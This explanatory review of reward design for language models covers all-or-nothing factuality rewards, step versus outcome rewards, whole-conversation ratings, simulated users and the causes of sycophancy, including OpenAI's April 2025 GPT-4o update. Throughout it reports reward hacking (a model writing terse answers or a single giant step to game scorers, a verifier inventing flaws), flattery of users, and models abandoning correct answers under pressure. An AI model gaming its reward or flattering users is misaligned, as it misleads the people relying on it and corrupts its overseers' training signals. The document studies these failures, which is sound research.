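*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a reward with no partial credit. An answer received 1 if a checker found nothing in it that contradicted retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the share of false claims in long answers from an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Rewarding the share of supported claims instead reduced false claims nearly as much, to 40.6%, but it lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge approximates human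 preferences, from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, that score was 53.9.

A model can also exploit all-or-nothing scoring by making fewer claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 20 claims passes about 36% of the time, and one with five claims passes about 77% of the time. When the drift penalty was too weak, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. In biographies, the successfully trained model made fewer than half as many claims as before training, but nearly as many correct ones (8.6 per answer, down from 8.8).

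This experiment shows that inspecting an answer in detail can still produce a reward that is easy to game. It doesn't directly test Wu's method, because it averaged the claim scores into one reward for the whole answer, which didn't show the model which sentence had lost points.

### Do mathematical steps still need their own scores?

In mathematics, outcome feedback scores the final answer and process feedback scores each step. If a model makes two errors that cancel out, outcome feedback gives it full marks, while process feedback penalizes both steps.

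Early research favored scoring the steps. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps, using word problems. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), training on answers alone needed fewer labels but often produced "flaky" reasoning, while step feedback substantially reduced reasoning errors. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of step-by-step labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites their work as evidence that supervising steps can improve reasoning.

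Automatic checking then made outcome feedback very easy to produce, because a program can score any number of attempts without a rater if the correct answer is known. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, lists step-level reward models among the team's unsuccessful attempts. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was correct. They also concluded that using a learned reward model to score steps inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits the reward model's mistakes. They still considered such reward models good at picking the best of several finished answers, which doesn't involve training a model against them.

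*Stop Summation* (2025) gives an example of this hacking. One way of computing the training signal penalized answers with more steps, so the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step, which left a step-by-step judge with no individual steps to compare.

Recent methods tend to rely mainly on checking the final answer and use step scores as a supplement. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that step scorers can reward fluent solutions that end in a wrong answer. Its method re-centers the scores of wrong attempts to remove this bias, and treats step scores as relative signals. Other developers no longer collect step labels from people. For example, PRIME, a method described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), derives step rewards from whether the final answers were correct.

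Scoring each step may still help a weak model, which seldom reaches the right answer and so learns little when only that answer is scored. Palandye and her coauthors trained a model with only half a billion parameters on grade-school problems. A program compared each calculation with a reference solution and rewarded the share that matched. The model reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% when only the final answer counted.

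The reasoning of the model trained on step rewards, however, seems to have become worse. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of its solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the model trained on answers and 56% for the untrained model. This conflicts with the claim in the paper's abstract that step rewards made reasoning more valid. An AI judge often found contradictions in the solutions, probably because each matching calculation was rewarded separately, whether or not it was consistent with the others. Giving the final answer 10% of the weight raised validity to 60% and lowered accuracy by less than three points. The sample is small (22% is ten solutions), so these differences are only suggestive.

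Proofs are harder to judge because they often have no final number to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that first lists the problems in a proof and then gives the whole proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The proof-writing model trains on that single score, so its reward depends on the whole proof even though the verifier inspects the parts in detail. At first, the verifier could get full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The team therefore trained a second model to check that the listed problems were real and justified the score. The rated quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

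### What falls between the parts

Raters who mark individual sentences can't mark an omission, because there is no sentence to attach it to. Wu's team had to judge missing information on the whole answer, and when it removed the reward based on those judgments, the model wrote concise, factual answers that left out relevant information. The thinner answers measured at Meta are another example.

A rater who checks one section at a time can also miss contradictions between sections. If the café's business plan assumes 20 seats in the section on rent and 60 in the section on sales, the rater may pass both, because either number could be reasonable. The grade-school mathematics experiment offers some evidence that rewarding parts can encourage such contradictions. In Wu's data, workers could mark text that didn't fit its context as incoherent, but incoherence made up only about 1% of the errors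 they found. Those answers were short, and contradictions are probably more common in long documents, but neither study tested that.

An answer can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took accurate summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell the events in a different order. In one example, a man's violence comes before a breakup and the woman's outing with someone else. The retelling puts the outing first, which makes it seem to have caused the violence.

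The researchers then measured how often AI evaluators scored the accurate version above the misleading one. With GPT-4o mini, a method that checked each fact separately did so 50.5% of the time, which is about chance, while judging the whole text did so 64.2% of the time. Newer models may do much better at judging whole texts. A better model wouldn't fix the fact-by-fact method, though, because splitting the text into separate facts discards their order before the checking starts. The researchers improved on existing fact-by-fact methods by adding a separate check on the order of events. The benchmark covers only this kind of deception, and it tested AI evaluators, not human raters.

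The claim that scoring sentences separately can miss misleading overall emphasis rests on argument rather than measurement. Suppose the café's bank summary spends nine sentences on the location, the menu and the owner's experience, and mentions in the tenth that the sales figure of 300 cups is the owner's guess. Nothing is false or missing, and no sentence contradicts another. A rater who scores the sentences one by one has no reason to mark any of them down, even though a banker could come away with far too much confidence in the sales figure.

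## What changes when raters compare whole conversations?

Even a rater who reads every sentence of a reply can misjudge it, because the value of some replies becomes clear only later in the conversation. Suppose the café owner asks, "How much do I need to open?" The owner is equally likely to mean the total cost of opening or the amount to borrow. The assistant can guess or ask which one the owner means. The numbers below are illustrative.

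| | Guess | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a rater who sees only the next reply | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the owner ends up with the right answer | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Cost of the extra exchange | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average score for the whole conversation | 0.5 | 0.85 |

Training on ratings of the next reply favors guessing, because the guess looks complete and the question hasn't answered anything yet, but training on ratings of the whole conversation favors asking. In the formula for the ideal endpoint of training, with β at 0.1, the next-reply scores multiply the odds of guessing by about 20, and the whole-conversation scores multiply the odds of asking by about 33. Guessing would still be better if one meaning had more than an 85% chance of being correct.

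Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this is why the assistants of the time seldom asked clarifying questions. GPT-4 and Gemini, for example, both answered a question about "football" without asking which sport the user meant. The researchers instead labeled replies after the next exchange. They took search queries that people had answered in several different ways and simulated a user for each answer. When a candidate reply was a clarifying question, each simulated user replied to it and the model then answered. The researchers ranked the candidates by how many users got the answer they expected. Direct answers won ties, to discourage needless questions.

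On 1,960 test questions, about 60% of them ambiguous, these labels improved three models' F1 scores by 4–5% over labels based on the reply alone. F1 combines how many of the expected answers a model gave with how many of its answers were expected. No human raters compared guesses with clarifying questions, so the study shows that the remedy works in simulation but doesn't confirm what the researchers suspect causes the problem.

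### Learning from finished conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, go further and rate only finished conversations. A rater sees two that began in the same way and picks the better one. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), then has to work out which replies helped. It does this with a *preference-based Q-function*:

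Q(x, y) = average of [P(finished conversation preferred to one by π′) − α × (drift from the starting model)]

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the next reply, π′ is an opposing policy, and α sets the penalty for drifting. Q is the chance that a rater will prefer the finished conversation to one of the opponent's, minus the penalty, if the assistant gives reply y and then follows its current policy. The opponent starts from the beginning of the conversation rather than from x, so even the best remaining reply gets a low score if earlier replies have spoiled the conversation.

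In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the current policy. Each round of training then sets

new probability of y ∝ (starting probability)^(αη) × (current probability)^(1−αη) × e^(η × Q(x, y))

where "starting" refers to the model before training and η is the size of the step. Replies that lead to preferred conversations become more likely. The researchers prove that the exact version of this procedure converges to a *Nash equilibrium*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time once the drift penalty is included. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this approach doesn't assume that every conversation has a hidden score. It therefore still works if raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

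However, luck is still a problem when raters compare whole conversations, as it was with short clips. In the café example, a lucky guess scores 1, while a question followed by the right answer scores 0.9. A rater who always picks the higher-scoring conversation therefore picks the guess 52.5% of the time, although asking is much better on average. If the rater calls it a tie when both conversations end in the right answer, asking wins easily.

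In the main experiment, Education Dialogue, a teacher model explained a topic to a student model with its own learning preferences. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original dialogues and judged which teaching was better. In the turn-level baseline, the judge compared two possible replies and considered their likely effect on the whole conversation, as human raters often do. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's conversations in a final test. "MTPO" refers to the better of two variants.

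| Comparison | 770-million-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation-level RLHF against turn-level RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO against turn-level RLHF | 72% | 95% |
| MTPO against conversation-level RLHF | 71% | 86% |

A second turn-level baseline continued the conversation after each of the two replies and let the judge compare the endings. This should have accounted for each reply's later effects, yet it did no better than the first baseline, winning 48.5% of comparisons under a smaller AI judge. MTPO beat it 63% of the time. The researchers suggest that such ratings go out of date because they depend on how the old policy would have continued. If so, part of MTPO's advantage comes from re-estimating the effects of replies as the policy changes, not only from the wider evaluation window.

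In a second experiment, Car Dealer, a model tried to sell a car for as much as possible. The experiment had no turn-level baseline and instead tested whether comparisons of conversations could replace the sale price as a reward. MTPO trained on a fixed set of comparisons scored an average of 58.6, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning on the price itself (58.4) and better than conversation-level RLHF (53.2). The customer's interests weren't part of the score, and a later section discusses the risk that longer-term rewards teach a model to manipulate people.

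Both experiments used T5 models, which were small even in 2024, and no person judged the teaching. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and say that in Education Dialogue they aimed to match Gemini Ultra's preferences, not people's.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A developer can also score a single reply by what it leads to. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, simulate the next few exchanges after each candidate reply. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, plays a user with a goal that the assistant can't see. The reply's reward is the average, over several simulated continuations, of

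task success − length penalty + interactivity score

Task success is measured by comparing the final document, program or answer with a reference. The length penalty grows with the amount of text in the conversation, and an AI judge scores interactivity. Since the candidate replies share the same history, a consistent difference in their results must come from the replies. Averaging the results before comparing them also keeps a lucky guess from making guessing look better than asking, because asking averages 0.85 and guessing averages 0.5.

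One of the paper's examples closely resembles the café question. A user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply guesses at the details and adds steps the user didn't want, such as deleting common words. The other asks about the details first. A judge rating immediate helpfulness prefers the guess. A test of the immediate result gives both replies zero, since one program is wrong and the other hasn't been written yet. Scoring the replies by the next two or three exchanges puts the question well ahead. In a comparison of reward designs on document editing, rewards based on future exchanges also produced better results than rewards based on the immediate reply. Looking two exchanges ahead gave the best balance between benefit and the computation required.

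The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it with simulated users. Its task scores were on average 18.5% higher than those of the same model only prompted to ask questions, but the absolute gains were modest. For example, accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

After training only on coding, the model also asked for clarification more often in a different task. It did so on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also answered clear questions directly less often, 72% of the time compared with 90% before. The model had partly learned when to ask, but it had also become more likely to ask in general.

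In a study, 201 people each wrote a document over at least eight turns with CollabLLM, the original untrained model, or a prompted model. The paper reports that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and that people finished 10.4% faster than with the original model. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings of CollabLLM rose while ratings of the original model fell. One user complained that the original model agreed with nearly everything, and another that CollabLLM asked for information it already had. The study didn't include a model trained on immediate ratings, so the evidence that looking ahead caused the gains comes from the simulations.

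### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

An assistant can learn to do well with a simulated user without getting better at helping people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant that differed only in which model played the user. AI judges scored whole conversations of up to five exchanges. One copy was trained with an ordinary language model told to act like a user, and another with a version of that model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to ChatGPT. Then 283 people tried pairs of assistants side by side on writing tasks.

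| Comparison | Win rate with real people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player, against original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that same role-player, but real people noticed no overall improvement. A larger role-playing model didn't help significantly, while a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

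This result is hard to reconcile with CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing model and still did well with people. The assistants, simulators and rewards all differed, so any of them could explain the difference. So could the human tests. Suh and colleagues had participants choose a reply at every turn, and the conversation continued from the choice. Participants could reject a clarifying question even if it would have improved the next turn. CollabLLM's participants rated one assistant over a whole conversation, so their ratings could reflect later benefits from its questions.

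Simulated users differ greatly from real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding as often as 77.8% of the time. The simulators were more cooperative and tended to provide all the details at once. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The simulators also tended to rate the agent generously. GPT-5.1, which the team examined closely, gave the agent much higher ratings than people did for being humanlike, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

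Two other papers find similar gaps between simulated and real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing. It reports that they differ greatly, but that combining simulators with complementary behavior narrows the gap. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) uses about 1,000 real conversations from 16 kinds of chatbot use and finds that simulators miss some behavior specific to particular subjects.

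Fine-tuning on real messages doesn't always make a simulator more realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, which is similar in design to the successful simulator in the writing study. On a 100-point index of resemblance to people, it scored 62, below GPT-4o's 71 and far below the 93 that groups of people scored when compared with each other. The researchers attribute the low score to its difficulty following complex role-playing instructions. A simulator that is good for training a writing assistant may therefore simulate an airline customer poorly.

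### When the judge doesn't see the complaint

A real user's next message often shows what was wrong with a reply. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much such feedback improves a revised answer and whether an AI judge detects the improvement. They took answers to 500 difficult prompts and planted four kinds of error, one at a time, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without. The team repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, which had no planted errors to check against.

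| Setting | Fixed with complaint | Fixed without | Judge prefers revision with complaint | Judge prefers revision without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 96% | 86% | 27% | 38% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 81% | 49% | 51% | 34% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 89% | 70% | 33% | 55% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 53% | 26% | 35% | 52% |

(The remaining judgments were ties. For the smaller model on planted errors, the fix rates are somewhat lower in the paper's text than in its detailed results.) The complaint led to more fixes in all four settings, but in three of them the judge more often preferred the revision made without it.

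Often both revisions fixed the problem and the judge could reasonably prefer either, so the researchers looked at cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed it. For planted errors, the judge chose the fixed answer 55% of the time with the larger model and 81% with the smaller one. For real complaints, the rates were only 34% and 54%.

The pairwise judge saw the two revisions and the conversation before the reply, but never the complaint. This is the usual evaluation window for turn-level rating. When a planted error was the only change, the judge recognized it, preferring the original answer to the damaged one at least 96% of the time. It had more trouble when the revisions also differed in other ways, and the revisions made without a complaint contained a larger share of style changes. An AI judge was also less accurate on problems it couldn't fix by itself, which are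 the problems where a user's complaint adds the most.

The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. A separate AI judge, which saw the complaint, decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. Its decisions agreed well with a human check on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). No pairwise judge in the study saw the complaint, so the study doesn't show how much seeing it would have corrected the preferences.

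### What conversation-level ratings cost

Collecting ratings of whole conversations takes a lot of human time. In the study by Suh and colleagues, people typically spent 78 seconds writing a message and 128 seconds choosing between two replies and explaining why, or about 17 comparisons an hour. Conversations in the CollabLLM study took 28 minutes on average, including breaks, and cost $10 each. At that pace, one person would need most of an hour to compare two conversations. Someone who only reads transcripts would be faster, but neither study timed that.

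Credit assignment, or working out how much each reply contributed to the result, is also harder because raters comparing two eight-reply conversations give one judgment for 16 replies. MTPO estimates each reply's contribution from many such comparisons, and CollabLLM isolates it by simulating several ways the conversation could continue from the same point.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) try another solution. Their simulated user privately rates the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5 before writing each message, so the assistant gets a reward at every turn. These rewards trained assistants about as well as a separate judge's scores did, with less than half the computing.

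The users in the simulator's training conversations hadn't given any ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from each conversation, including the user's next message. Only 14% of those messages criticized the assistant and 1% praised it, so the rest gave little direct evidence of what the user thought. Prompt satisfaction can also reward the wrong reply. The café owner would probably have given a high rating to the forecast in which the assistant accepted 300 cups a day, because the mistake hadn't caused any trouble yet.

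Two conversations can also diverge, which makes them harder to compare. After a few exchanges, one café owner may be discussing rent while the other discusses staff, and one may have been easier to help. A rater can then compare the users instead of the assistants. Suh and colleagues avoided this by having both assistants reply to the same history at every turn, but this meant returning to turn-level choices. There is little direct evidence of how well people compare conversations that have diverged. In a small trial, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that people struggled to compare even two long replies to the same message, because the details were hard to track and the subjects required expertise. Comparing two whole conversations is probably harder.

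Raters may also give too much weight to how a conversation ends. None of these studies tests this in people, but CollabLLM had participants rate the assistant every three turns and again at the end. Researchers could use that design to check whether the final rating follows the last part of the conversation more closely than the earlier parts.

Automatic scores can have this bias built in. The customer-service tasks used by Zhou and colleagues include a check that passes or fails each conversation based on the final state of a database. People considered 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. One reason is that the check can't distinguish an agent that failed from one that correctly refused a request that was against company policy.

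### When is rating one reply enough?

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on single replies, with the same AI judges and scoring instructions. It replied to real conversation histories, so training needed no simulated user. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, it won 57–63% of comparisons against each assistant trained with a role-playing simulator. Against the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, it won 49.3%, a statistical tie.

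WildBench favors training on single replies, because it tests only the last reply to a fixed history, so its scores can't reflect the benefit of a question that helps later. In full conversations with five different simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher than the one trained on single replies every time, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. For the models in this study, then, training on whole conversations was worse than training on single replies when the simulated user was unrealistic, and at most slightly better when it was realistic.

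The type of task probably matters too. When the researchers compared the assistants trained with the two kinds of simulator, the fine-tuned simulator helped most in creative writing, role-playing and editing, where success depends on finding out what the user wants. They found no significant difference in mathematics and coding, and suggest this is because a correct answer there depends mainly on the assistant's problem-solving ability. If a request is clear and a rater can check the answer immediately, there may be little to gain from waiting to see how the conversation ends.

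## How much sycophancy comes from rating one reply at a time?

In the café story, the assistant accepted the owner's guess of 300 cups a day and later said the numbers looked strong. This is *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the evidence supports. An AI could learn it from ratings in two ways.

Raters may prefer the flattering reply because they like agreement (the taste explanation). They would then choose it however much of the conversation they saw, and the remedy would be different raters or different instructions. Or they may prefer it only because they judge it before anything has gone wrong (the window explanation). In that case, they would have chosen differently if they had also read the owner's later messages or seen the sales nine months later, and the remedy would be to show them more of what happens after the reply.

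Most of the direct evidence suggests that raters reward sycophancy because they like agreeable replies and because they often don't know those replies are wrong, two causes that are easy to confuse. The case that sycophancy comes from rating one reply at a time rests mainly on argument and on one company's account of its own mistake.

### What do the ratings reward?

The best-known evidence that ratings encourage sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper begins by showing that five assistants of the time gave way easily. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answer and asked whether it was sure.

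The team then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 labeled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model predicted the human choice from a weighted sum of those labels. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

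Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful replies. Because the data came from one rating procedure, it can't show whether raters who saw more of the AI's behavior would have chosen differently.

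Another of the team's experiments comes closer to separating the explanations. A user states one of 266 misconceptions, and one reply agrees convincingly while the other corrects the user and explains why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of replies. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The workers weren't the user, so the agreeing reply didn't flatter them. A longer transcript wouldn't have exposed the false claim, because it was already in the reply. The workers weren't allowed to look anything up, and the most likely reason for their mistakes is that they didn't know the answer.

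During reinforcement learning, Anthropic's Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But using Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an older model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning started, so some of its sycophancy came from earlier training.

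*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Meta, separates deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. The study used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

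| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because agreeing with a valid claim is the right answer. More worryingly, the bottom row shows that voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website, strongly favored responses that endorsed invalid moral claims. The annotators for Community Alignment, recruited in five countries for a study of differences in values, slightly disfavored them.

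Raters in all three datasets chose between alternative responses, so it's hard to attribute these differences to how much of the AI's behavior they saw. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point instead to who the raters were and what they were instructed to do. The datasets also contain different claims and different models' responses, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A training experiment in the same paper provides cleaner evidence. An AI judge scored responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under 20 pairs of instructions. One set in each pair stressed a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and the other stressed its opposite. The instructions for social harmony, for example, rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test questions,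 compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 pairs, and the average gap had been only 0.3 percentage points at step 10.

The researchers picked values they expected to encourage sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions. The effect is also small. But the judge saw the same kind of thing under both sets of instructions, so the difference must come from what it was told to value, which supports the taste explanation.

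### When does training amplify a preference for agreement?

Training can amplify a slight preference for sycophancy in the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which this happens.

Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the share that agree before training. Ideal training, as described in the first section, weights each reply by e^(reward/β). Write m₁ for the average of e^(reward/β) among the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ for the average among its correcting replies. Then

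change in the share that agree = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Because of the factor p(1 − p), the increase is small if the model almost never endorses the false belief.

If β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and the condition for sycophancy to increase is simply that agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. With stronger training, a few replies with very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correcting reply scores 1, while agreeing replies score 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the other time, for an average of 0.5. With β at 10, the share of agreeing replies falls from 20% to 19.4%, but with β at 1 it rises to 59%, because training makes the few agreeing replies that score 5 much more likely.

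The next step is to trace the reward gap back to the raters. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply matter here. For each such pair, let P be the chance that a rater prefers the agreeing reply, and calculate

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, B equals the gap in average reward. A positive B then means gentle training increases sycophancy.

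Gentle training can reduce sycophancy even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. If they prefer it 60–40 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it 99–1 in the tenth, B is about −0.09 and sycophancy falls. If the choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, B must be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors to guarantee a positive gap. For example, if every preference lies between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by two percentage points on average, a B above 0.22 is enough. A steady 56–44 preference for agreement would produce that.

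Shapira and colleagues tested the theory with public reward models, using 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. As the theory predicts, picking the highest-scoring reply from larger sets made the chosen reply more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

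penalty = β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

This correction produces the policy closest to the result of ordinary training among those no more sycophantic than the starting model. In the example above with β at 1, the penalty is about 1.8 points and the share of agreeing replies stays at 20%. So the correction prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove existing sycophancy. It also requires a way to detect agreement during training, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers didn't train a model with their correction, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when used to choose among finished replies.

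In the paper, the prompt can be a whole dialogue history, and the same algebra works if raters judge complete conversations instead of single replies. According to the window explanation, B is positive when raters see only one reply, and smaller or negative when they also see what follows.

The paper suggests another influence on B. People who rate answers to their own questions may favor agreement more than independent raters do, partly because they share the mistaken belief. The researchers didn't test this conjecture.

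### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT are rating answers to their own questions. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, whose training had used those clicks in a new way. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

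OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs data. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

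OpenAI had some warning before the launch, because some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

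The best support for the window explanation comes from an earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

Neither post includes measurements to support that diagnosis, and OpenAI's description of its training gives some evidence against it. OpenAI says its reward signals score the model's response to each prompt. If the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy back, also worked this way, then scoring one response at a time can't have been enough to cause the problem. The update gave more weight to users' approval, which fits the taste explanation better. The A/B test also fits that explanation better, because users could have whole conversations with the model and still seemed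 to like it, although OpenAI conceded that the test lacked the signals needed to detect sycophancy.

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and to delaying a launch over problems with a model's behavior even if the A/B results were good. It didn't explain in its posts how it would measure long-term satisfaction or over what period. Tests of its later models, described below, still find plenty of sycophancy, but they can't show how OpenAI has changed its training.

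### Where in a conversation does sycophancy appear?

If sycophancy mostly appeared late in conversations, that might seem to be evidence that training on single replies causes it. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) ran 390 scenarios in which a simulated user presses an assistant for agreement or praise over five messages. The eight assistants tested were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at 54% and its newer GPT-6-Astra at 27%.

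For each failed conversation, an AI judge quoted the sentence that showed the failure most clearly. Only 6% of these sentences came from the assistant's first reply. The share rose with every reply, to 31% in the fifth. An even spread would have put 20% in each.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 500 medical questions, in 1.2 million trials. In single-turn trials, the user's first message included a false medical claim. In multi-turn trials, the model answered first and the user then challenged it with the same claim. The models gave in 2.53% of the time in single-turn trials and 6.99% in multi-turn trials. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave in more often in single-turn trials (0.81%) than in multi-turn trials (0.41%).

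Fabricated evidence had opposite effects in the two formats. Citing several fake sources raised the single-turn rate from 1.99% to 3.08% but lowered the multi-turn rate from 8.69% to 5.67%. The written reasoning of two of the models showed more scrutiny of the user's evidence when it arrived as a challenge. These models seldom reconsidered their own earlier answer at length, but when this took up more than 40% of the reasoning, they gave in about 77% of the time.

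*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used the longest conversations, at up to 25 turns. An AI model played a confidently wrong user who adapted each challenge to the assistant's last reply. On 100 questions containing a false assumption, four commercial models had endorsed the assumption 25–51% of the time by turn 5 and 65–97% by turn 25. These figures include a few questions the models got wrong from the start. On questions built on a stereotype, the range rose from 0–41% to 20–62%.

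When researchers could read a model's reasoning, they found the correct position still there in 50–89% of the collapses they analyzed, so ignorance doesn't explain most of these collapses. Emotional appeals were the most effective, weakening the model's position 44% of the time, compared with 20% for fallacious logical arguments.

### Does late failure point to single-reply rating?

The tests account for part of this pattern. In FIGS, the simulated user follows a plan of increasing pressure and is instructed not to back down just because the assistant sounds confident. Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote two scenarios for each slot, and when only one made a particular DeepSeek model fail, they kept that one. So the benchmark favors scenarios that cause failure, and the pressure in those scenarios peaks late.

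Some kinds of failure also can't easily happen in the first reply. An assistant has to take a position before it can abandon one, and only 2% of the failures where it abandoned a position were in the first reply. Of the failures where its initial judgment already leaned toward the user, 17% were in the first reply, close to what an even spread across replies would give. The judge also quoted the clearest failure rather than the earliest, so some failures began before the quoted sentence.

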